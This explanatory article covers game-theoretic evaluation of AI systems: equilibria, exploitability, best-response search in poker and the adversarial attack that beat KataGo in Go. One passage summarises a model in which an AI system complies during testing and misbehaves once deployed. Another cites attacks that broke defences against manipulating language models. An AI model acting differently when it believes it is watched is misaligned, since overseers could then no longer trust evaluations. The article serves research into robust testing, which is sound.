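# Game-theoretic evaluation of AI systems under adversarial interaction

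## Games, strategies and equilibrium: the background

Game-theoretic evaluation uses game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which several parties make choices that affect one another, to test AI systems and measure how well they do. It applies mostly to systems that have opponents, such as a program that plays poker, a language model that haggles over a price, or a filter that must stop attacks by people who know it is there.

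The ordinary way to evaluate an AI system, usually a model together with its prompt and tools, is to run it on a fixed set of inputs and average the scores. The average is a sound estimate of how the system will do on further inputs of the same kind, as long as whatever produces them has no stake in the result. An opponent, who does have a stake, can study the system, search for the inputs it handles worst, and send only those. A system that fails on one input in ten thousand will look nearly perfect on a fixed test, but may fail every time against an opponent who has found that input.

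Average-case evaluation measures how a system does on typical inputs, while worst-case evaluation measures how it does on inputs chosen to hurt it. The two can give very different results for the same system. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models, most of them in over 90% of attempts, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. To define the worst case, an evaluator must specify what the opponent can do, what it wants and what it knows. Game theory has a standard vocabulary for this.

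### Players, payoffs and best responses

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines a payoff as a number that reflects how desirable an outcome is to a player, "for whatever reason". When the player is an AI system, someone has to choose these numbers, and they are often just the score that the evaluator chose to count.

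In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, the payoffs to the player who chooses the row are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The column player gets the same numbers with the sign reversed. Whatever one player gains, the other loses, so the game is zero-sum, as are chess and two-player poker. Haggling is instead a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. The buyer and seller disagree about the price, but both may prefer a deal to no deal.

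A strategy is a complete rule for what a player does in every situation it can meet. In rock-paper-scissors that is a single choice, while in chess it includes a reply to every possible position. A strategy is pure if it involves no randomness and mixed if it randomises. The payoff of a mixed strategy is the average over the random draws.

Suppose a program plays rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Always playing paper against it earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 per game. Rock earns 0 and scissors earns −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that earns the most against the other player's strategy.

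In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock averages 0 against opponents who choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. So does every other strategy, because each move is as likely to win as to lose against such opponents. An evaluator therefore can't use this test to distinguish the rock program from a perfect player, however many games they run, even though an opponent who notices the pattern will beat the program every time by playing paper.

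A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Write $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff, $\sigma$ for the whole list of strategies and $\sigma_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except $i$. The condition is that for every player $i$

$$u_i(\sigma) = \max_{r_i} u_i(r_i, \sigma_{-i}),$$

where $r_i$ ranges over all the strategies, mixed ones included, that player $i$ could use instead. In other words, every strategy in the list is a best response to the others. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in pure strategies, since for any pair of moves at least one player would rather have played something else. It does have one in mixed strategies: both players choose each move a third of the time. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium once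 players may randomise.

He also showed that an equilibrium strategy gives positive probability only to moves that are best responses. So if a player mixes two moves in equilibrium, both must earn that player the same expected payoff. One can therefore find mixed equilibria by hand by choosing each player's probabilities to make the other player indifferent between the moves they mix.

### The minimax guarantee

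Imagine a very pessimistic player who assumes that, whatever mixture she picks, her opponent will find the reply that hurts her most. She can still choose the mixture whose worst result is least bad. Game theorists call this a maximin strategy. Her opponent can reason the same way and choose the mixture that holds her best result as low as possible. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite two-player zero-sum game these two calculations arrive at the same number:

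$$\max_{\sigma_1} \min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) = \min_{\sigma_2} \max_{\sigma_1} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2).$$

On the left side of the equation, player 1 fixes her mixture and player 2 replies to it. On the right side, player 2 fixes his mixture first and player 1 replies. In rock-paper-scissors with only pure strategies, the player who replies has an edge, so the left side would be −1 and the right side 1. Mixing removes that edge, and both sides are 0. The number the two sides share is called the value of the game.

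*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that the Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are exactly the pairs in which player 1 uses a maximin strategy and player 2 uses a minimax strategy. A system that plays its part of an equilibrium is therefore guaranteed at least the value of the game on average against any opponent, even one that has read its code but can't see its random draws. In equilibrium, the opponent can't raise its own payoff by changing strategy, and since the payoffs sum to zero, it can't lower the system's payoff either. Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee, as the amount a worst-case opponent gains beyond what equilibrium play would allow.

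The guarantee only sets a minimum average payoff. A program that plays each move a third of the time earns 0 on average against a program that always plays rock, although playing paper would win every game. If the aim is to beat weak opponents by as much as possible, equilibrium play is often the wrong choice.

Two-player zero-sum games are also comparatively easy to solve. Finding a maximin strategy means solving a linear program (maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints), which computers can do in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table. Conitzer reports that nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding even one Nash equilibrium in general two-player games, and results from complexity theory suggest that none exists. Even in zero-sum games, the payoff table can be too large for linear programming to be practical, as it is for chess.

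Outside two-player zero-sum games the one-step argument breaks down, because an opponent may be able to hurt the system at no cost to himself. Turocy and von Stengel give an example in which a software vendor can inspect a customer who may be violating a licence. The vendor's payoff comes first:

| | Customer complies | Customer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor does not inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
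| **Vendor inspects** | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

In the only equilibrium, the vendor inspects with probability 0.1 and the customer cheats with probability 0.2, which gives the vendor −2 on average. If the customer instead cheats every time, the vendor's equilibrium strategy earns 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−6) = −9.6. The customer loses nothing by doing this, since at that rate of inspection she earns 0 on average whether she cheats or complies. The vendor could guarantee itself at least −6 by always inspecting, but this safest strategy is not an equilibrium strategy, because a customer who expects an inspection complies, and the vendor would then do better not to inspect.

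The guarantee does not hold with three players, even when the payoffs sum to zero, because two players can change their strategies together at the expense of the third. Equilibrium only means that no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

### More than one equilibrium

In another of Turocy and von Stengel's games, two firms that want to communicate must each decide, without consulting the other, whether to buy high- or low-bandwidth equipment. Low-bandwidth equipment works equally well whatever the other firm has, while high-bandwidth equipment is the better choice only if both firms have it.

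| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Low** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both firms choosing High is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Low, even though each firm then earns half as much. In a third equilibrium, each firm chooses High with probability one half, and High and Low both earn 1 on average.

When a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, their strategies are interchangeable, in Nash's term. Player 1's strategy from one equilibrium and player 2's from another also form an equilibrium, with the same value. The bandwidth game lacks this property. If one firm plays High and the other plays Low, the firm playing High earns 0. Two AI systems that each play well with their training partners can therefore do badly with each other, and either system's score depends on which partner the test supplies. The game also has no single equilibrium payoff to use as a benchmark.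 Low is not obviously a mistake, since it guarantees a payoff of 1 whatever the other firm does.

Even when the equilibrium is unique, it need not be a good target. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mixed-motive game, each player can cooperate or defect. In Turocy and von Stengel's version, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. An evaluation that scored systems by their closeness to equilibrium in this game would give the highest score to two defectors, who earn half as much as two cooperators.

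### Game trees, hidden information and who moves first

Game theorists usually use a payoff table for simultaneous choices and a tree for moves made in a definite order, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that neither pairing is required. In a tree, each branching point is one player's turn to move, each branch is an action that player can take, and the payoffs are listed where the branches end.

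A tree also has to record what players know. It does this with information sets, which are groups of situations that a player cannot tell apart when choosing. The player must therefore act by the same rule throughout an information set. In poker, situations with the same visible cards and the same bets so far belong to one information set, whatever hand the opponent holds.

We can draw rock-paper-scissors this way too. Player 1 chooses first, in secret. Player 2 then stands at one of three points in the tree, but all three belong to a single information set, so he has only three pure strategies. If he can see the first move, the actions and payoffs stay the same, but the information set splits into three. He then has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 pure strategies, because he can pick a separate reply to each move, and one of these strategies wins every game.

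Moving first looks like a pure handicap in this example, but in mixed-motive games it can be an advantage. A Stackelberg game has a leader, who commits to a strategy and cannot take it back, and a follower, who sees the commitment and then responds. The name comes from an economist's model of two firms, one of which fixes its output before the other. Conitzer uses this table, with the leader's payoff first:

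| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at once, Up is better for the row player whatever the column player does. The column player can work this out and picks Left, so each gets 1. If the row player can lead by committing to Down beforehand, the column player, now the follower, does best with Right, and the leader gets 2. The leader does better still by committing to a mixture. If she plays Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, the follower still prefers Right, and she earns 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. By moving closer to an even split, she can get as near to 2.5 as she likes. This requires the follower to see the probabilities but not the draw. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proved that in two-player games of this kind, a leader who commits to a mixed strategy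 does at least as well as in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. In the zero-sum case, her best commitment is her maximin strategy.

A deployed AI system is often in a position like the leader's. Its behaviour stays fixed until the next update, and anyone with access can probe it for weeks before acting. If the system responds predictably, it has in effect committed to a pure strategy, which in a zero-sum contest may be as bad as announcing "rock" before a game of rock-paper-scissors.

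The leader's advantage is also fragile. At an even split in Conitzer's game, the follower is indifferent, and if he chooses Left, the leader gets 0.5 instead of 2.5. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that this fragility is typical. When the payoffs of a finite two-player game are drawn at random, the leader's best commitment is, with probability one, either pure and stable, or mixed and unstable under small deviations in the follower's response.

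Real followers also have to infer the leader's strategy from a limited number of observations. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) gives a zero-sum example in which the follower's uncertainty lets the leader earn more than the theoretical payoff, with a surplus that shrinks exponentially as observations accumulate. In another of its examples, the benefit of commitment disappears entirely. The zero-sum example matters for testing because an opponent who has seen little of a system may be much weaker than the worst case. A good result against such an opponent is weak evidence of how the system will do once opponents have had time to watch it.

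### Three uses of game theory in evaluation

Researchers who evaluate AI systems use game theory in three ways, and the results support different claims.

An evaluator can use games simply as test tasks, having the system play chess, poker or a bargaining game and recording the score. This requires no equilibrium theory, and the score measures how well the system played against the opponents it faced.

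Game theory can also supply the measure of performance. One measure is how much the best possible opponent could win from the system. Another is how the system would rate against a mix of rivals that no player would have reason to change. The same poker matches can be used for both kinds of evaluation. Counting the chips won treats poker as a task, while estimating what the best possible opponent would have won applies a game-theoretic measure. The system need not know any game theory or pursue a goal to be measured this way. For example, a program that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors has a definite worst case, which is losing every round to an opponent that always plays paper.

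In the remaining use, the test itself is an evaluation game, with the evaluator and the tested system as players. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) models an evaluator who tests one copy of an AI system, sees whether it complies or misbehaves, and decides whether to deploy a second copy. If the system cannot tell the test from deployment, the two situations lie in one information set, and the system has to follow the same rule in both. If it can tell them apart, it may comply in the test and misbehave in deployment, so a clean result is weak evidence of how the deployed copy will behave. Unlike a worst-case score, this analysis depends on an assumption about how the tested system chooses, though Kovařík and colleagues need only assume that it behaves as if it reasoned strategically, whatever goes on inside it.

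## Exploitability: how much a worst-case opponent can gain

The minimax guarantee gives evaluators a standard for judging a single strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, let $v_1^*$ be the value of the game to player 1. Hold her strategy $\sigma_1$ fixed and let the opponent choose whichever reply $r_2$ leaves her with the least. Her exploitability is the gap between the two:

$$\delta_1(\sigma_1) = v_1^* - \min_{r_2} u_1(\sigma_1, r_2).$$

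A player's loss is her opponent's gain, so her exploitability is also the amount his best response earns him above his equilibrium payoff. It is zero if she plays a maximin strategy and positive otherwise.

The earlier rock-paper-scissors player, who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of 0.25 a round to an opponent who always plays paper. The value of the game is 0, so her exploitability is 0.25. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, although both players break even on average against an equilibrium player.

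### NashConv and its conventions

Researchers often have one strategy for each seat at the table and want a single number for the pair. The usual choice is NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone:

$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma) = \sum_i \Big[\max_{r_i} u_i(r_i, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\Big].$$

NashConv is zero exactly when $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, the $u_i(\sigma)$ terms cancel, so NashConv is the sum of what a best responder would earn in each seat. It can be computed without knowing the value of the game, which is in general as hard to find as an optimal strategy (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020, *Approximate Exploitability*).

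Papers define "exploitability" differently. Timbers and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, report half of NashConv, which is the same quantity in a two-player game. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians*, use NashConv undivided and note that people sometimes call it exploitability.

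If the biased rock-paper-scissors player plays a copy of herself, NashConv is 0.5 and the average is 0.25. If she plays an equilibrium player, who contributes nothing to the sum, the figures are 0.25 and 0.125. Her reported exploitability could therefore be 0.125, 0.25 or 0.5, depending on her opponent and on whether the evaluator reports the sum or the average.

### Computing a best response in a small poker game

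Kuhn poker is a toy game played with one jack, one queen and one king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Player 1 passes or bets a second chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 either calls (matches the bet) or folds (gives up the pot). If player 1 passes, player 2 can bet, and player 1 must then call or fold. If both players pass, the higher card wins. A player wins or loses two chips if someone calls a bet, and one chip otherwise.

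Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, give complete strategies for several weak players of this game. One of them, the "nit", never bets or calls with a jack or a queen, and always does both with a king. Suppose an exploiter knows this and moves first. Its average winnings in chips are:

| Exploiter's card | Bet | Pass, then fold if the nit bets |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −0.5 | −1 |
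| Queen | −0.5 | 0 |
| King | 1 | 1 |

With the jack, the exploiter faces a queen or a king with equal probability. Betting wins one chip against a queen, because the opponent folds, and loses two against a king, because the opponent calls. Betting therefore loses half a chip on average, while passing always loses one, so the exploiter should bet. With the queen, passing is better because it wins one chip against a jack and loses only one against a king, for an average of zero. With the king, the exploiter wins one chip on average. The three cards are equally likely, so the exploiter earns (−0.5 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 1/6 of a chip per hand.

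If the exploiter moves second, it earns 1/3, because it knows after a pass that the nit doesn't have the king. The exploiter's average over both seats is 0.25, which matches the figure in Murgoci and colleagues' table. The equilibrium payoffs are −1/18 for the first player and 1/18 for the second, so they cancel over the two seats, and the nit's exploitability is 0.25 chips per hand.

The general procedure works backwards from the ends of the game tree. Where the exploiter's opponent acts or the dealer deals a card, the program averages the values of the branches using their known probabilities. At each of the exploiter's information sets, it adds up each action's value across the hidden situations in the set, weighted by how likely each situation is, and keeps the action with the highest total.

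Hidden cards complicate this because the exploiter has to choose one action for the whole information set. If it could see the opponent's card, then with a jack it would bet against a queen and pass against a king, and its first-seat winnings would double from 1/6 to 1/3. A program that picked the best action separately at every point in the tree would therefore overstate the nit's weakness.

The weights also depend on how the opponent plays every card it might have. Suppose the exploiter has the queen, passes, and then faces a bet. If the opponent is the nit, it must have the king, so the exploiter should fold. An equilibrium player in the second seat bets every king and a third of its jacks here, so it has the king with probability 3/4. Calling then earns 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × (−2) = −1, the same as folding. If the opponent bluffed any more often, calling would be better. An evaluator therefore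 needs to know how the tested system would have played cards it was not dealt, which may not be clear from a modest record of its matches.

Computing exploitability exactly requires visiting the whole game tree, so it is feasible only when the game is small enough. Kuhn poker has only 12 information sets. Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards and two betting rounds, has fewer than a thousand, and Timbers and colleagues could compute an exact best response in 30 millionths of a second. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, computed exact figures for games with about 27 million information sets. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets, has around $10^{160}$ decision points, too many for any computer to visit.

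### Nearly solving limit hold'em

Two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises has $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ decision points, which makes it barely small enough for an exact calculation. *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, extended from a 2015 article) describes the computation of a strategy very close to an equilibrium.

Their algorithm, CFR+, is a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, in which two learning programs play each other over and over. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by using the best single strategy in hindsight. CFR+ tracks a version of this for each action at each information set and favours the actions with high regret. In self-play, the players' average regrets are directly related to exploitability. After $T$ rounds, player $i$'s average regret is

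$$R_i = \max_{r_i} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(r_i, \sigma_{-i}^t) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(\sigma^t).$$

The first term is what a best response earns against the opponent's average strategy. When we add $R_1$ and $R_2$, the second terms cancel because the game is zero-sum, leaving the NashConv of the two average strategies. So as both regrets approach zero, the average strategies approach equilibrium.

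The researchers compressed the stored strategy and regrets from 262 terabytes to under 11 terabytes and split the work across 200 computers. They then checked the strategy by computing a best response, using a method that exploits regularities in the game to traverse the game tree faster.

To decide how close was close enough, they imagined a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That comes to 61,320,000 hands. The big blind, a forced bet, is the unit of stakes in poker, and the result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. At 95% confidence, the smallest edge this opponent could detect is

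$$1.64 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}} \approx 0.001 \text{ big blinds per hand.}$$

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because their strategy's exploitability is below a thousandth of a big blind. A perfect opponent would beat it by a little on average, but would have at least a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of play.

### Local best response

For larger games, evaluators give up on the exact answer and look for an opponent that is merely good at beating the tested system. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, proposed local best response, an exploiter that plays hands of poker and does three things before each action:

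1. It works out how likely the tested program is to have each possible hand, from how often the program would have made its earlier bets with that hand.
2. For each action on a short list, it estimates the winnings by allowing for an immediate fold and otherwise supposing that the program will simply call until the end.
3. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

The method needs the tested program to supply its strategy for every hand it could have in a given public situation, within minutes.

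Lisý and Bowling used an exploiter against leading no-limit poker programs, including the second and third best in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. All of them were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Such a player loses 0.75 big blinds per hand on average, giving up the big blind in one seat and the small blind, which is half as large, in the other. Programs that used card abstraction, which shrinks the game by grouping similar hands and playing them alike, lost over 3 big blinds per hand. Programs without card abstraction had to consider very few bet sizes instead, and the exploiter could take advantage of that too.

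These programs had done well against one another. A program can therefore place high in a competition and still lose four times as much per hand to a worst-case opponent as a player who always folds.

### Learning a best response

Local best response relies on a poker-specific rule of thumb, which Timbers and colleagues replaced with a learned one. Once the tested system's strategy is fixed, the opponent can treat its moves as part of the environment, like the deal of the cards. Finding a best response is then a single-player problem, so reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on rewards) can be applied to it.

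The exploiter combines learning with search. At each decision it draws possible hidden cards for the opponent, with the correct probabilities given the opponent's strategy. It simulates play from there and uses a neural network to estimate the value of situations it doesn't play out to the end. It runs many simulations per decision (800 in the games with hidden information), then chooses an action according to how often the search tried each one. The network then trains on these choices and on the results of the games. During the search the exploiter can consult the opponent's strategy but can't see the opponent's actual cards.

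In Leduc hold'em, the method found a NashConv of 4.46 for a program trained by reinforcement learning, close to the exact value of 4.78. That program was slightly more exploitable than one that chose its actions at random, which had an exact NashConv of 4.74.

The researchers also ran both approximate methods on three very simple strategies in no-limit hold'em with a short list of bets, where they could calculate the correct answer. The figures are NashConv in big blinds per game:

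| Tested strategy | Exact | Local best response | Learned best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 |
| Random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

Neither local best response nor the learned exploiter is reliably better, even against strategies as simple as always calling or playing at random. Local best response does very well against the player who always calls, because it assumes every opponent will do that. Against the random player it misses a third of the available winnings, because a good reply requires planning several steps ahead. The learned exploiter wins almost everything available from the random player but misses nearly a third against the caller.

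Timbers and colleagues also report that local best response sometimes wins more when it may only fold or call than when it may also bet. A true best response can't do worse when it has more options.

Learning also takes a lot of computation. In Leduc hold'em it took 150 seconds, about 5 million times as long as the exact calculation, and the researchers see no strong case for it where an exact answer is feasible. For chess and Go, they used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day.

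### A failed search proves little

Any particular opponent earns at most what the best response earns. For every reply $r_2$, therefore,

$$\delta_1(\sigma_1) \ge v_1^* - u_1(\sigma_1, r_2).$$

If an exploiter wins heavily, the tested system has a weakness at least that large, allowing for luck in a finite number of games. Failure to win doesn't rule out a weakness, because a different search or a larger budget might find one.

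Timbers and colleagues found that a trained exploiter can fail to beat a chess program that other programs can beat. They trained their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself, and tested the exploiter against copies saved at different stages. It beat the copy saved after 50,000 training steps but none saved after 100,000 or more. Yet the network in those later copies couldn't beat the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level without search, and with search it couldn't beat Stockfish above level 5. The researchers think the exploiter started out too weak to win a single game, so it had no wins to learn from. The same method did find a way to win in Go.

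The bound can be negative. Kubíček and colleagues trained a program for no-limit hold'em that roughly tied with Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker competition, over 900,000 hands. Local best response lost to it, scoring −1622.7 (the paper gives no unit). Exploitability is never negative, so this result puts no useful limit on how much a better opponent could win. They also report negative figures for some strategies in Blotto, another test game, where they trained the exploiter by reinforcement learning.

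Comparing two systems by their lower bounds is risky for the same reason. One system may look safer only because its weaknesses are harder for the chosen method to find. Yu and colleagues, who compared several training algorithms in large games, gave every exploiter the same network design and 10,000 training updates, and they warn that the tightness of the bound depends on how well the exploiter was trained. They also had the systems play each other and got broadly the same ranking. This is only weak reassurance, because programs in the poker competition had already done well against each other while being badly exploitable.

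Showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound on its exploitability. That takes either a complete best-response calculation or a proof about the algorithm that produced the strategy, like the one that relates regret to NashConv. Networks trained in large games rarely have either. Yu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their algorithm converges to an equilibrium, but say the proof doesn't apply to the practical version they tested.

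### Safe play and winning play

An unexploitable strategy can win much less from a weak opponent than a best response would. In Timbers and colleagues' experiments, a near-equilibrium program for Leduc hold'em won only 30% of what a best response would have won from the weak learned program. In Liar's Dice, the figure was 87%. Murgoci and colleagues report that in Kuhn poker, equilibrium play earns nothing on average against the nit or against a "maniac" who bluffs with every jack, while a best response earns 0.25 chips per hand against each.

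Winning more means taking a risk. If we think our opponent is the biased rock-paper-scissors player, we could play the equilibrium mixture most of the time and switch to paper with probability $p$. If we are right, we gain $0.25p$ per round on average. In the worst case, the opponent always plays scissors and we lose $p$ per round on average, so our exploitability is $p$. If those are the only two possible opponents, switching raises our expected score only when we are more than 80% sure that we face the biased player. An opponent who knows our strategy could pretend to favour rock and then change to scissors.

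Two projects from 2026 tried to get most of the winnings while giving up little safety. Murgoci and colleagues trained AlphaExploitem, which uses the record of earlier hands against the same opponent, by having it play earlier versions of itself and a set of weak players. In Kuhn poker it earned about 0.38 chips per hand against the seven weak players from training, where equilibrium play averages 0.08 and perfect best responses would average 0.41. Without the record of earlier hands, its winnings fell to 0.09. Against seven players it hadn't trained with, it earned 0.10, which was about half of what was available but more than twice what equilibrium play earns against those players.

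Caen and colleagues made the trade-off explicit in the training of StratFormer, which plays Leduc hold'em. The program learns from a blend of two teachers, one playing an equilibrium strategy and the other a best response to the current opponent. For an opponent with exploitability $\varepsilon$, the equilibrium teacher has the weight

$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = 0.35 \times \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{0.40}\right),$$

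so that the program copies only the best response once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.40 big blinds per hand. On 12 opponents that it hadn't trained with, StratFormer earned an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play. Most of this came from a single, wildly aggressive opponent, against whom it gained 0.821. It did 0.050 worse than equilibrium play when facing an equilibrium player, and 0.171 worse against a mildly weak opponent who calls too often. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds.

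A version trained only on best responses gained about as much on average, 0.102, but lost 0.101 against equilibrium. This suggests that the blend reduced losses against equilibrium with little or no reduction in average gain, though the figures for this version come from a single shorter run.

Both papers claim their programs are safe because they lose little to an equilibrium player, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. In Murgoci and colleagues' own tables, the nit and the maniac also lose nothing on average to the equilibrium player, yet both are exploitable for 0.25 chips per hand. A better test would be to train or compute an exploiter against the finished program. Most of the weak opponents also followed fixed rules, and the one that changed style did so every 50 hands. None of them tried to mislead the program about how they play.

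### Where the measure breaks down

A strong chess program that always loses to one obscure line of play has the same exploitability as a program that resigns on the first move, because a worst-case opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also reporting how much training an exploiter needs before it starts to win. This measure distinguishes the two programs, but it depends on the exploiter's learning method as well as on the tested system.

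Outside two-player zero-sum games, NashConv still measures how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium, but a low score no longer means that an opponent can do little harm. In the software inspection game, the equilibrium has a NashConv of zero, yet the customer can hurt the vendor badly by cheating every time. She gains nothing by doing this, so measuring the vendor's weakness by the opponent's gain would give zero. With three players, NashConv also doesn't measure what two of them could gain by acting together.

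In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv splits into one part for each strategy, and each part is the same whatever the opponent plays. In other games, it also generally becomes impossible to score a system separately from its partners. In the bandwidth game, for example, NashConv is zero whenever the two firms buy the same equipment. If one buys High and the other Low, each could gain 1 by switching, so NashConv is 2, and this score can't be attributed to either firm's strategy alone.

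All of these calculations require a strategy that stays fixed while the opponent searches for a reply. If developers retrain the system or change its prompt, the old figure may no longer apply. A program like AlphaExploitem, which adjusts to its opponent from hand to hand, is still fixed in the formal sense, but its strategy covers a whole session. A best response might play badly for fifty hands to teach the program a bad habit, then exploit that habit. To find such a plan, an evaluator would have to search the game tree of the entire session, which grows with every extra hand and soon becomes too large for an exact answer, even in Kuhn poker.

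## Training an opponent to find a system's weaknesses

To train an exploiter, an evaluator freezes the tested system and rewards a second program for beating it, as Timbers and colleagues did in poker, chess and Go. Beating one fixed opponent is usually easier than playing well against everyone, so a small exploiter can be enough. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues trained a program called Solly to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. In a three-player version, Solly won an average of 0.17 units per hand from two elite human players, although over 100 hands that could easily have been luck. The researchers then trained small neural networks, each against two frozen copies of Solly, and the networks won about 0.25 units per round. Three copies of Solly playing each other would average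 zero, so Solly's training had not reached an equilibrium. Exploiters won about 1 unit per round from a much earlier version, so training had still made Solly harder to exploit.

How much an exploiter can find depends partly on its access to the tested system. With black-box access, it can only play against the system and see the replies. With gray-box access, it can also run the system's neural network on any input. With white-box access, it can read the network's weights as well.

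An attacker with enough computing power could train a stronger player, but this would reveal little about the tested system's particular flaws. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore looked for a cycle in which the exploiter beats the tested system, the system beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the exploiter. They also compared the computing power used to train the exploiter with that used to train the system. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations a system handles badly instead of training an opponent. A real opponent would still have to bring those situations about.

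### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then looks ahead from the most promising moves. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Even with no search, the network plays about as well as a top-100 European player.

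The researchers had gray-box access. Their exploiter used a training method similar to KataGo's own, with three main changes:

1. It played against a frozen KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It started with a randomly initialised network and faced early, weak versions of KataGo first, moving on to stronger ones as it began to win.

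The third change deals with the problem Timbers and colleagues suspected in chess, where an exploiter that never wins has no wins to learn from. KataGo's design also helped the exploiter somewhat. It trains the network to predict things such as who will own each point on the board, and the exploiter could learn from these predictions even in games it lost.

The first exploiter won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 days on a single V100 graphics processor, about 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The exploiter claimed a corner of the board and scattered a few weak stones through the large area that KataGo surrounded. KataGo could easily have captured them, but it passed. The exploiter then passed too, which ended the game, and it won under the scoring rules.

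### The dispute over the scoring rules

Human Go players usually agree at the end of a game on which stones are "dead", meaning that they could not escape capture, and remove them before counting. Computers often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which don't require agreement. Under the version in this test, the exploiter's weak stones stayed on the board, so KataGo got no points for the territory around them.

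Several Go players objected to the result in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*. One argued that KataGo would have won the example games under any rules people use, and that its users would want it to pass as it did. On this view, the exploiter had merely found a mismatch between the computer rules and the real game.

Wang and colleagues reply that the rules KataGo lost under were among those it had trained on, and that its network receives the rules as an input. They had set KataGo to use these rules and had turned off the optional features that make it play more like a human.

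Another commenter accepted most of this but pointed out that such positions may have been rare in training, and that a little search lets KataGo detect the danger. The paper's results support the point about search. Against KataGo with only 8 visits, the exploiter won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo's search in full, and 15% when it used the method from its training, which takes less compute. People seldom run KataGo with so few visits. The passing attack exposed a real error by the network, but the error has little practical importance.

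The researchers then patched KataGo to pass only when passing was safe, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They repeated the training from scratch and got a second exploiter with a completely different strategy, which does not depend on how dead stones are counted. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%.

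| KataGo's search per move | Version | Games won by exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits | Patched | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits | Original | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | Original | 82% of 50 |
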